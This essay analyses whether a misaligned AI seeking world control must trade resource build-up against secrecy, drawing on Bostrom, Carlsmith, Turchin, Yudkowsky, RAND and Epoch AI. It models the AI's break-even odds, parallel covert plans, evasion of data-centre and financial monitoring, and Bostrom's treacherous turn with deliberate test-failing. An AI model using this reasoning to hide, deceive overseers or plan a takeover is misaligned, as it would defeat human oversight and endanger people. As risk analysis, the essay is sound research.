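# The conflict between building strength and staying hidden for an AI seeking dominance

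## The argument that building strength conflicts with staying hidden

Suppose an AI that wants to seize control of the world from people and keep it needs a hundred units of some resource, such as money or computing power, to succeed if all goes well, and three hundred if much goes wrong. It then has a reason to gather the extra two hundred, but doing so takes time and leaves traces, and people who notice the traces may stop the AI before it is ready. On this argument, the AI must either run a high risk of discovery or make its attempt poorly prepared.

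In an invented example, an AI that gathers ten units of resources a month needs ten months to reach the first hundred and thirty to reach the full three hundred. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent each month, the AI has about an 82 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten months and about a 55 per cent chance for thirty. Waiting for the larger stock is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the attempt at least about one and a half times as likely to succeed. Real resources would not arrive at a steady rate, and a large stock is probably easier to spot than a small one, but the AI would still have to weigh the benefit of more resources against the added risk of discovery.

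The AI in this argument is hypothetical. As far as anyone knows, no AI system has tried to take over the world or secretly built up resources to do so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the most competent humans, "remains only a theoretical possibility". They also point to present systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the signal that developers use to train them. This is some evidence that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes, but not that they have long-term plans for power.

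### The main terms

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The goals need not be hostile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the later debate, used the example of a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It could still come into conflict with people, because more computers would let it calculate more digits and because people might switch it off.

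In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes AI systems that make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, using models of the world accurate enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. Saying that such a system "wants" something is shorthand for this behavior and doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. Carlsmith hypothesizes that these systems will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, since power helps with almost any objective. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against people trying to stop it. The idea that an AI would hide comes from this adversarial relationship.

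Bostrom calls what the AI is after a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. He suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage, or been in a position to get one, from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, what counts as such an advantage depends on the agent's situation. A technology that would have been enough to take control of the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also take much more power than destroying it, because the winner might have to withstand every existing and future attack. The figure of one hundred units in the example therefore rises whenever the AI's opponents grow stronger, including while the AI is still gathering.

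Margin, also called slack, is strength beyond the minimum that a plan needs if all goes well. It comes in three forms. An AI could bring extra force, such as three hundred units where a hundred might be enough, which helps if it has underestimated the opposition. It could hold reserves to replace whatever it loses. Or it could prepare several plans in parallel, so that a mistaken assumption in one does not end the attempt.

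The build-up is the period when an AI gathers the resources for an attempt to take control. Its footprint is the set of traces that others could observe: computing use, payments, construction, messages and accomplices. Even a large footprint can go undiscovered, because somebody has to look at the traces and understand them.

### Bostrom's covert and open phases

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sketched an AI takeover in four phases, which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 8*. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that can help to improve itself. The system then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities rise steeply. In the third phase, covert preparation, the AI forms a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and, if necessary, escapes human control. This phase ends when the AI is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy.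 In the last phase, overt implementation, it carries out the plan openly and may begin by removing human opposition.

Bostrom's reason for expecting an AI to hide while weak came from his criticism of a proposal to keep a new AI in a closed test environment and release it only if it behaves well. An AI with unwelcome goals could pursue them better after release, so it would have reason to behave well during the test. An AI with good goals would also behave well, so the test cannot distinguish the two if the badly motivated AI is capable enough to understand its position. Bostrom added that such an AI might also conceal its abilities, for example by underreporting its progress or deliberately failing difficult tests, to avoid causing alarm too soon. He called the later switch from cooperation to open action the "treacherous turn".

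This gives a clear reason to hide, but it does not show that hiding would hold the AI back, and in Bostrom's own scenario it does so rather little. This is partly because the AI is already strongly superintelligent when covert preparation begins, so it needs few outside resources. Bostrom thought that one compliant human helper would probably be enough to see it through the covert phase. He also thought that an AI would keep secrets better than a human organisation, because an AI whose parts all share its goals does not have to worry about informers or factions, as human conspirators do.

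The conflict between strength and secrecy matters much more if intelligence does not easily turn into power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that it may not, in a review of Bostrom's book that Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous physical power. Davis replied that a much larger increase had come before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligent machine might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith raises a similar doubt, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. If Davis is right, a very intelligent AI would still have to collect much of its strength from the world outside, as machines, money and allies, and people could see at least some of that, whereas there may be very little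 to see if Bostrom is right.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Taking control of the world against resistance and bad luck requires margin.
2. Margin requires a build-up, and the build-up has a footprint.
3. People would notice the footprint and recognise what it means in time.
4. They would then respond effectively.

The conclusion is that a misaligned AI seeking control must either act with a thin margin, and so a substantial chance of failure, or not act at all.

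"In time" in premise 3 means before the AI has a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues argue that people's only chance to stop an AI bent on resisting them would come before it became superintelligent, and they report that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI early enough. Premise 3 also combines two separate abilities. An accountant may notice an unusual series of payments without suspecting an AI, and a security team may suspect an AI without realising how far its plans extend. Sometimes there may be nothing unusual to notice, because people have approved the AI's growth.

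Premise 4 is separate because people can understand a danger and still fail to act on it. One reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* worried about an AI that trades shares so well that it comes to own a large part of the world's wealth. Another answered that the world would close the stock markets permanently before letting one trader become that dominant. The second reader was assuming premise 4, which is plausible for a danger as obvious as one owner buying up everything. People might respond more weakly to a less obvious build-up. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no concrete experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, at least for now.

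The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41 per cent. An AI avoids the conflict if any one of them is false. Its plan could work without surplus strength, or its source of strength could leave no visible trace. It could also go unrecognised, or people could recognise it and do too little. Each premise therefore needs its own test, and the evidence differs from one to the next. Military history, for example, bears on how much surplus strength an attacker needs, while the record of secret organisations bears on how long a build-up can escape notice.

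Carlsmith's report sets out six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones, that lead from building capable AI agents to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do on the order of a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The conflict between strength and secrecy matters mainly for the step from the fourth premise to the fifth. If the conflict is real, some AIs that would otherwise have taken control would fail or never try. Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He called the first figure highly unstable, and neither figure isolates the effect of concealment.

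The conclusion that the AI would act with a thin margin is only partly reassuring. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself frighten the other. People would fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI would expect people to shut it down. Both might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would have preferred to cooperate. Better detection could therefore push an AI into an early, badly prepared attempt. Such an attempt is more likely to fail than a well-prepared one, but it could still do a great deal of damage.

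### Turchin's three contradictory tasks

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, stated the conflict directly in a short post, *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*. "Rogue AI" often means any AI that pursues goals against human interests, as it does in *Rogue AIs*, part of a series of posts on catastrophic AI risks. Turchin uses the term more narrowly, for a misaligned AI that has escaped from its owners. He says this AI must hide from humans and other AIs, improve itself to gain an advantage over other AIs, and accumulate money, allies, computing power and robots until the right moment to take over.

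Turchin argues that hiding, self-improvement and gathering resources interfere with one another. Large training runs, which produce more capable models, would make the AI easier to observe, so an AI that hides cannot conduct them. Without improving itself, it has no lead over its rivals and cannot take over the world. Gathering resources draws effort away from self-improvement and also makes the AI more visible. Turchin accepts that a rogue AI could do the three in separate periods, but says this would take longer than the path open to an AI with unlimited access to computing power. The delay matters because a rogue AI has to compete with every other AI project. He compares it to "just another AI startup with additional burdens", which are hiding its owners and its final goals.

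Turchin adds competition to the four premises. In their simple form, time is dangerous to the AI because each extra month gives people another chance to discover it. For Turchin, time is also dangerous because rivals keep improving, even if nobody ever finds the AI. Bostrom's scenario leaves this danger out by assuming that the superintelligence has no peers yet. His own estimates give some indication of how long that assumption might hold. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and human spaceflight, he estimated the gap between the first superpower to succeed and the second at one to sixty months. For three of them, the gap was four months or less. An AI that needed thirty months to gather its three hundred units would take much longer than that, although lags between Cold War weapons programmes are only a rough guide to lags between AI projects.

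Turchin's conclusion is also weaker than that of the four-premise argument, because he claims only that the three tasks would slow a rogue AI down, not that they would force it to act with a thin margin or give up. His post gives no estimate of the delay and no evidence about how visible a training run would be. One reader objected that small AI companies already do training runs whose details nobody outside knows. Turchin agreed but replied that the firms selling them data-centre capacity presumably know who their customers are.

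He did not think an escaped AI was the most likely winner in any case. He thought its main competitor would be an AI that pretends to be fully aligned and works with the owner of a large AI company, each helping the other gain power. That AI could openly train on the company's computers and spend its money, and would need to hide only its real goals.

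## Whether taking control requires a margin at all

An AI could do without margin if a plan with no strength to spare were already very likely to work, or if the AI were willing to gamble on a plan that would probably fail. Premise 1, that taking control requires margin, therefore holds only if a plan without margin has a lower chance of success than the minimum the AI would accept.

### Carlsmith's five factors

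The second number depends on what the AI wants and what it stands to lose. Carlsmith analyses this in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He considers a planning AI that cares about results far enough ahead for a takeover to serve its goals. He assumes it chooses roughly by expected value, weighting how good each possible result would be by how likely it is. This AI compares its favourite takeover plan with its best benign alternative, meaning its best option that does not involve taking over.

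The comparison depends on five factors. The first is the AI's own estimate of its chance of success. The second, which Carlsmith calls ambition, is how much the AI values having taken over. Ambition depends on the kind of takeover that is possible, since an AI that could win only by wrecking the world might not want what was left. Failed-takeover aversion is how much the AI dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing, even if the plan works. Non-takeover satisfaction is how much it values the best benign alternative.

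In a follow-up essay of February 2025, Carlsmith illustrates the factors with an employee who is considering stealing from her company by hacking into its payment system. Her best benign alternative is to keep doing her job. If the theft succeeds, she gets about $10 million but has to move abroad and live under a false identity. She puts her chance of success at about 50 per cent. If she fails, she might only be unable to get into the system, or the police might catch her. She also dislikes lying and stealing. Wanting the money is not enough to make her try, because she may like her job, fear arrest or think theft is wrong.

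### The break-even chance of success

Let W be the value to the AI of winning, F the value of trying and failing, and B the value of the best benign alternative, and leave inhibitions aside for the moment. If the AI has a chance p of succeeding, an attempt is worth on average pW + (1 − p)F. Trying beats the benign alternative when this is more than B, which rearranges to:

p > (B − F)/(W − F)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of success. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the AI and failing is worth 0. If it gets most of what it wants by cooperating, so that B is 80, it should try to take control only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. If it can expect little from cooperating, so that B is 10, any chance above 10 per cent is enough. If, in this second case, the AI also regards failure as a disaster worth −100, the break-even chance rises to 110/200, or 55 per cent, because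 it would be risking 110 to gain 90.

A bare plan with a 30 per cent chance of success would therefore be good enough for the AI with little to lose, but the contented AI and the one averse to failure would need a margin. The most desperate AI expects people to shut it down whatever it does. For that AI, B is hardly better than F, so the break-even chance is close to zero.

This makes early, weak attempts more likely than Bostrom's scenario of patient covert preparation suggests. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that waiting may be risky for an AI that is still in training, so it might try to seize power sooner. People would then face attempts from less capable AIs than they had expected. If the AI's estimate of its own chances was even roughly right, most such attempts would fail, but premise 1 doesn't rule them out.

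At the opposite extreme, Carlsmith discusses Bostrom's example of an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip. Bostrom imagined that it might take over the world to check repeatedly that the paperclip existed. Carlsmith answers that a takeover would look much less appealing if it carried even a 1 per cent chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed. In the formula, an AI that is already 99.9 per cent sure of its paperclip has a B of 99.9 on a scale where W is 100 and F is 0, so it should attempt a takeover only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure of winning.

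Inhibitions further raise the break-even chance, since they reduce what a successful takeover is worth. If the AI values victory at 100 but its dislike of the necessary steps subtracts 30, winning is worth a net 70. An AI with a benign alternative worth 80 would then never try, however good its chances.

All of this uses the AI's own estimate of its chances, which Carlsmith assumes to be at least fairly accurate. An overconfident AI might believe a bare plan had an 85 per cent chance of success when the true figure was 40 per cent. It would then go ahead without the margin it needed, even if it was quite content with its benign alternative.

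### How much an AI would value cooperation

Because B matters so much, readers of Carlsmith's 2024 essay argued about how large it would be. One guessed that B would be very close to zero for a misaligned AI capable of takeover. He expected almost no overlap between the AI's values and people's, and did not think people could credibly promise the AI a share of the future in return for good behaviour. He also thought that an AI whose best plan seemed harmless would probably choose plans that looked harmless while slowly shifting the balance of power in its favour.

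Another reader thought B could be large. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its work and lawfully buy an enormous number of them. To conquer the world, it would have to pay for a war, risk early exposure and face everyone with a motive to resist, including other AIs. He pointed out that people also differ in their values but seldom try to overpower one another. When a third reader replied that these problems only meant takeover would be hard, he answered that "A takeover can be both possible and easy without being rational", because the AI might do even better by compromising.

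The fact that few people try to take over the world is weak evidence of what they would do with a realistic chance of succeeding, because hardly anyone has one. The argument about trade is stronger, but it holds only if the AI expects people to let it own property and keep what it earns. Two AIs could have the same goals and abilities, yet one that expects to be able to buy most of what it wants has a break-even chance near 100 per cent, while one that expects people to retrain or delete it has a break-even chance near zero.

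People can therefore influence how much margin an AI needs. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. He compares using both to the way societies prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

An AI could gain margin by recruiting other AIs as allies, but victory would then be worth less to it. Carlsmith notes that an AI that has to work with AIs whose values differ from its own can expect a smaller share of the power afterwards. If two equal partners split a prize of 100, each gets 50. With F at 0 and B at 40, each partner's break-even chance of success is 80 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for an AI acting alone. The alliance therefore increases the margin only if it raises the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points.

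### Several plans at once

Parallel plans are the easiest form of margin to quantify. Suppose an AI launches k plans together, and each independently has a chance s = 0.3 of working. If nobody can discover the plans, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − s)^k, which is 30 per cent for one plan, 76 per cent for four and 97 per cent for ten.

Now let people discover each plan before the launch with a chance d of 0.1. The result depends on what happens to the other plans when one comes to light. Under shared exposure, the discovery of one leads to the discovery of all of them, and the whole attempt fails. The AI then needs every plan to stay hidden, which has a chance of (1 − d)^k, and at least one of them to work. Its overall chance is:

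(1 − d)^k × [1 − (1 − s)^k]

If the discovery of one plan leaves the others untouched, the AI loses only the plans that people find. Each plan then has a chance of s(1 − d), or 27 per cent, of both staying hidden and working, and the overall chance is:

1 − [1 − s(1 − d)]^k

| Number of plans | Shared exposure, d = 0.1 | Shared exposure, d = 0.01 | Separate exposure, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 27% |
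| 2 | 41% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 50% | 73% | 72% |
| 6 | 47% | 83% | 85% |
| 10 | 34% | 88% | 96% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | over 99% |

Under shared exposure with d at 0.1, the chance of success peaks near 50 per cent at four plans and then falls. Each added plan multiplies the chance of staying hidden by 0.9, but adds less than the last to the chance that at least one works. The fifth plan raises that chance from 76 to 83 per cent, a relative gain of about a tenth, which doesn't quite make up for the extra risk of discovery. When the risk per plan is only 1 per cent, the peak comes later, at about 88 per cent with ten plans. With separate exposure there is no peak, so another plan always helps, though by less and less.

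If the AI that valued failure at −100 and needed a 55 per cent chance counts being discovered as a failure like any other, it would not try with d at 0.1 and shared exposure, because it could never reach 55 per cent. With separate exposure, three plans would give it a 61 per cent chance. The contented AI that needed 80 per cent would have to prepare six plans with separate exposure, and the desperate one could go ahead with a single plan.

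Reality probably lies between the two cases. If the discovery of one plan exposed the rest half the time, the AI's best chance of success would be about 64 per cent, with six plans. The AI itself links its plans, because people who traced one back to it might shut it down and end them all. Copies running on separate machines with separate human helpers would be harder to connect, but more helpers would mean more people who could reveal the plans.

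Separate plans can still conflict with hiding if each needs its own money, equipment or computing power. Ten plans would then require about ten times as much gathering as one, and therefore a longer build-up. The AI could instead divide a fixed stock among its plans, but each plan would then be weaker. If the 30 per cent plan became ten plans with a 3 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one worked would fall to about 26 per cent. Parallel plans therefore conflict with hiding only if each needs its own resources or people can connect them. Otherwise, an AI can add as many as it likes without making itself easier to stop.

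The calculation favours the AI in one respect, because plans that look independent may all depend on the same mistaken belief, such as a wrong idea of how quickly governments would react. If there were a 20 per cent chance of a mistake that ruined every plan, no number of plans would raise the AI's chance of success above 80 per cent.

### Easy victory

The arithmetic so far depends on the assumption that any single plan will probably fail. The main objection to premise 1 is that this assumption is wrong, because a sufficiently capable AI could win easily by many routes, or by one small route that does not require it to build up resources first.

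Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He claims that a system with high enough cognitive powers and some reasonable channel to the outside world could easily become overwhelmingly powerful without relying on human infrastructure. In his usual illustration, an AI with internet access develops microscopic machines using only commercial suppliers and one person who does not know they are working for an AI. The machines copy themselves, spread unnoticed and then kill everybody at the same time. He presents this as a lower bound, because a real superintelligence might find something better.

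In this story, people could observe only a few orders and payments and one helper before the end. The AI has an enormous margin by the time it strikes, but that margin comes from knowing how to build the machines and from their ability to multiply, not from a long period of gathering strength. The objection therefore counts against premise 2 as much as premise 1, because even an AI that insisted on a near-certain victory would hardly have to show itself to get one.

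Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, that chapter, "We'd Lose", considers, among other questions, whether even a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. Reviewers disagreed about this part of the book. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* wished that the book had defended some of its assumptions better, but accepted that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish to keep people alive could probably kill them. A reviewer for Lawfare listed who would win such a conflict as one of three unsettled questions.

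Carlsmith argues that the classic argument for AI catastrophe, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, depends heavily on takeover being easy. He does not try to show that easy takeover is impossible. He reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. People will build AIs that plan and pursue goals, and some of these AIs will be able to take over very easily by a wide variety of methods. Most goals would give such an AI at least a slight reason to prefer a takeover. With so many methods available, it could find one that did not conflict with its inhibitions, and success would be almost certain, so it would take over.

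If takeover is not so easy, the later steps of the classic argument no longer follow from the earlier ones. When the chance of success is 99.99 per cent, almost any preference for winning is enough to make the AI try, which is why the argument can rest on so few assumptions about what the AI wants. But an AI that requires an 80 per cent chance will not try if its chance is only 70 per cent. Inhibitions also matter more. If the AI could win only by hacking data centres or deceiving people, training it to be averse to those actions might stop it, and Carlsmith thinks even fairly imprecise training could be enough in some cases.

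In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would be able to take over by itself if AI abilities had risen extremely fast. He does not think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world by then. The superintelligent AI's developer might have used them to strengthen computer security and monitor its behaviour, and rival companies would have AIs that were also improving quickly. He is also unsure how much of an advantage superintelligence would give over a very large number of fast AIs that were only somewhat better than people. But he is less optimistic about the danger that these other AIs would join the first one or rebel on their own.

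### Small routes to victory

Whether one small route would be enough depends largely on what a very capable AI could build and how much it could do without experiments, both of which are matters of technical dispute. Yudkowsky relies on existing analyses of what self-copying molecular machines could physically do. He also says that critics used to ask how a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes with high accuracy.

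AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that AI can solve problems in biology much sooner than many people expected. It is weaker evidence that an AI could design a new kind of machine without testing it, because AlphaFold 2 learned from a large collection of protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over decades. No such collection exists for machines that nobody has built. In *Contra EY*, a blogger similarly asks whether an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error. If it could not, it would need laboratories, materials, staff and repeated attempts, so even this small-scale route would require a build-up.

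People who expect AI to speed up technology enormously are similarly divided. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI replies that such debates pay too little attention to what building these things would physically involve. Even if Cotra is right, a hidden AI might not be able to do the same, because her claim concerns a whole civilisation of AIs working for a year or more, a much larger effort than Yudkowsky's single AI with one helper. *One does not simply replace the humans* examines another part of Yudkowsky's claim, that an AI could become independent of human infrastructure so quickly.

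Defenders of the small route can answer that nanotechnology is only one example. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers of very rapid AI progress, along with technologies not yet thought of. Some of these would not be small routes, since drone swarms need factories, but the number of possibilities does help the objection. If there were ten conceivable small routes and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being feasible, the chance that at least one was feasible would be about 40 per cent. These figures are invented, and the real chances are probably not independent. If no reliable superweapon can be designed without testing, several of the routes would fail for the same reason.

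### RAND's study of extinction

The most detailed attempt to check particular routes to human extinction comes from RAND, a research organisation. Michael Vermeer, a scientist there, described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Setting aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone, they examined whether it could do so through nuclear war, disease or climate change.

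Their findings, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), differed by route to extinction. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not determine whether engineered diseases were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. They concluded that deliberately heating the planet with extremely potent greenhouse gases was a true extinction threat, although they were unsure how an AI would help bring it about.

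Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, though not impossible. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating once people were no longer there to maintain it. These demanding requirements support premise 1 for the routes the team examined. The climate route, for example, would take a few hundred million tonnes of gas, produced without international monitors finding out. The need to keep operating without people also applies to a quick attack that uses few resources. An AI that killed the people who ran its power stations would soon lose its electricity unless it had already replaced them, and replacing them would itself be a build-up.

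RAND's researchers also acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill everybody. But an AI that did this would have more preparations to hide.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that the RAND team had examined three routes without explaining why a superintelligence would keep to them. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing everyone and cause extinction later, if it wanted to. Its example was the Netherlands, a country of nine million, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

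The objection about control is right about the RAND study, because an estimate of how hard it is to kill everyone does not show how hard it is to rule them. But the Dutch example is a poor illustration of how little it takes to win, because the Netherlands surrendered to a much stronger army that had already invaded and could have bombed other cities. Relatively few deaths were enough because Germany had a large margin and the Dutch knew it. An AI without visible forces would have to convince people some other way that resistance was hopeless.

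Not all of RAND's work is sceptical. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by another RAND team, describes loss of control as increasingly plausible, citing early signs of deception and self-preservation in advanced AI models. These signs suggest that AI might escape oversight, not that it could defeat everyone who opposes it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), this year's International AI Safety Report found that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios lists several abilities that would have to improve greatly first, including long-term planning, hiding actions and resisting shutdown.

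Some defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case does not need a sudden leap to vast superintelligence. *Contra Collier on IABIED* points out that the scenario in the second part of their book deliberately uses AIs that cannot improve themselves much. This makes the danger easier to believe in, but it weakens the objection to premise 1. An AI that is only somewhat more capable than people is less likely to find an effortless route to victory, and so more likely to need a build-up.

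AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mentions the possibility that highly destructive ideas are within reach of minds only slightly better than human ones, which would let an AI win quickly without being vastly superior. Nobody knows whether such ideas exist. If they don't, a modestly superior AI would have to take control in the other way AI Impacts describes, by gradually accumulating power and resources.

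## What a build-up of resources leaves for others to see

Strength and secrecy conflict only if the footprint in premise 2 also grows with the margin. If the extra two hundred units in the opening example left no more traces than the first hundred, the only drawback of gathering them would be the time it took. Resources differ a good deal in how much their footprint grows. A larger data centre is easier to see, but a thousand stolen passwords take up hardly more room than ten.

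### Computing power

An AI would need computing power to run copies of itself and to train more capable successors. It could own the machines, rent them or use other people's without permission.

Large AI data centres are very visible. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually learn of a new one from news reports, company announcements or older databases, then look for it in satellite images. Three features together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, so public records provide more detail. When the researchers read that Amazon had built data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They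 also found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data centre.

Observers can also estimate how much power a site uses. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much computing equipment is inside. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the estimates from its cooling model were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But the model's first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

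Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September 2026 its database covered 86 sites and about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A later estimate is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. A research group with no legal powers can thus locate something like half of the total. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a firm, Semianalysis, that also tracks data centers by satellite and sells the results to companies.

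These figures describe companies that mostly do not try to hide. Many of the discoveries began with an announcement or a newspaper story, and an AI building in secret would provide neither. The coverage figure therefore probably overstates how easily the same methods would find its site. Smaller sites are also harder to find, and Epoch AI expects to have missed many below 100 megawatts. But a 100-megawatt site would still cost $3 billion to $4 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. Somebody would have to sell the chips and lend or receive the money.

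Keeping up with rivals makes the footprint even larger. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that pace continued, an AI that took thirty months to build up would need eight times as much capacity to match the largest site at the end as it would have needed at the start.

Renting computing power leaves no new building to photograph. Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a data centre, or how much of it, because the contracts between AI companies and their suppliers are secret. A reader of *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* objected that large training runs already happen in secret, and had in mind young companies such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines.

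That reader and Turchin, who pointed to the companies' suppliers, both have a point, because they were talking about different observers. The public may know nothing about a training run while the supplier knows the customer's name, how it pays and how many chips it uses. The supplier may still not know what the chips are computing, and it has little reason to ask whether a person is really in charge of the company that pays. It probably looks more closely at larger orders, since a customer who wants a hundred chips is one of thousands, while one who wants a hundred thousand has to negotiate. The companies' privacy therefore shows that a large run can escape the public's notice, but not that it can escape everyone's.

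Governments could see more of a build-up than they do now. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced AI chips to uranium and proposes that states keep reliable track of where the chips are by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using chips that can report their location. The proposal is also meant to stop chip smuggling, which suggests that some chips already reach buyers whom governments would have refused. If states adopted it, almost every chip an owner added would increase what governments could see.

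### Money

An AI would need money to pay for nearly everything else. Banks, tax offices and trading partners would ordinarily see its transactions. The law in most countries requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

Money becomes more visible in steps as it accumulates. A small account is one among millions, but larger sums bring new duties to disclose. In the United States, for example, an investor who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's shares has to declare it. A large sum alone is not alarming, though, because companies and rich people gather money all the time. A bank that sees every payment of a profitable software business may find nothing to report, even if an AI runs the business.

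An AI also has to convert money into other resources before it can use it to defeat anyone. Buying those resources takes time and leaves a second set of traces with the sellers. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is very fast for construction but slow for an AI that suddenly discovers it needs more strength. A reserve of money is therefore less conspicuous than a reserve of machines, but less useful in an emergency.

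### Machines and factories

An AI might need machines to use force, to build things or to replace the people who keep its electricity running. Each machine takes material, energy and space, so their footprint grows almost in proportion to their number. Component makers, electricity companies, planning officials, neighbours and satellite operators would each see part of this footprint.

The evidence from data centres applies only partly to robot factories. Outsiders can identify a data centre by its unusual need for cooling and backup power, but a factory that makes robots for an AI may look like one that makes robots for a car company, so people could see all of it without learning its purpose. However, a factory needs suppliers and, until robots can do all the work, staff, any of whom might notice something odd. Machines are probably the hardest resource to gather without witnesses, and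 an AI would need them if it could not otherwise survive the loss of the people who run its power stations.

### Access to other people's systems

An AI that entered other people's computer systems could take money, information or computing power from them. The owners' security staff would be the first people able to notice, and there are good figures on how long they take to do so.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that the Google-owned security company carried out in 2025. The median dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone discovers the intrusion, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs under false identities. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders lasting access, the average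 was 393 days.

The overall median makes defenders look quicker than they are, because many criminals reveal themselves. *M-Trends 2026*, the company's own announcement of the figures (Kutscher, 2026), contrasts criminals who want immediate impact with spies who want to stay. In 44 per cent of ransomware cases, in which attackers typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would behave more like the spies.

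If the chance of discovery is the same every day, a median of 122 days before discovery gives an intruder about an 18 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten months and less than a 1 per cent chance of staying hidden for thirty. With an average of 393 days, the chances are about 46 and 10 per cent. The opening example, which used an invented 2 per cent monthly chance of discovery, gives the intruder much better chances of 82 and 55 per cent.

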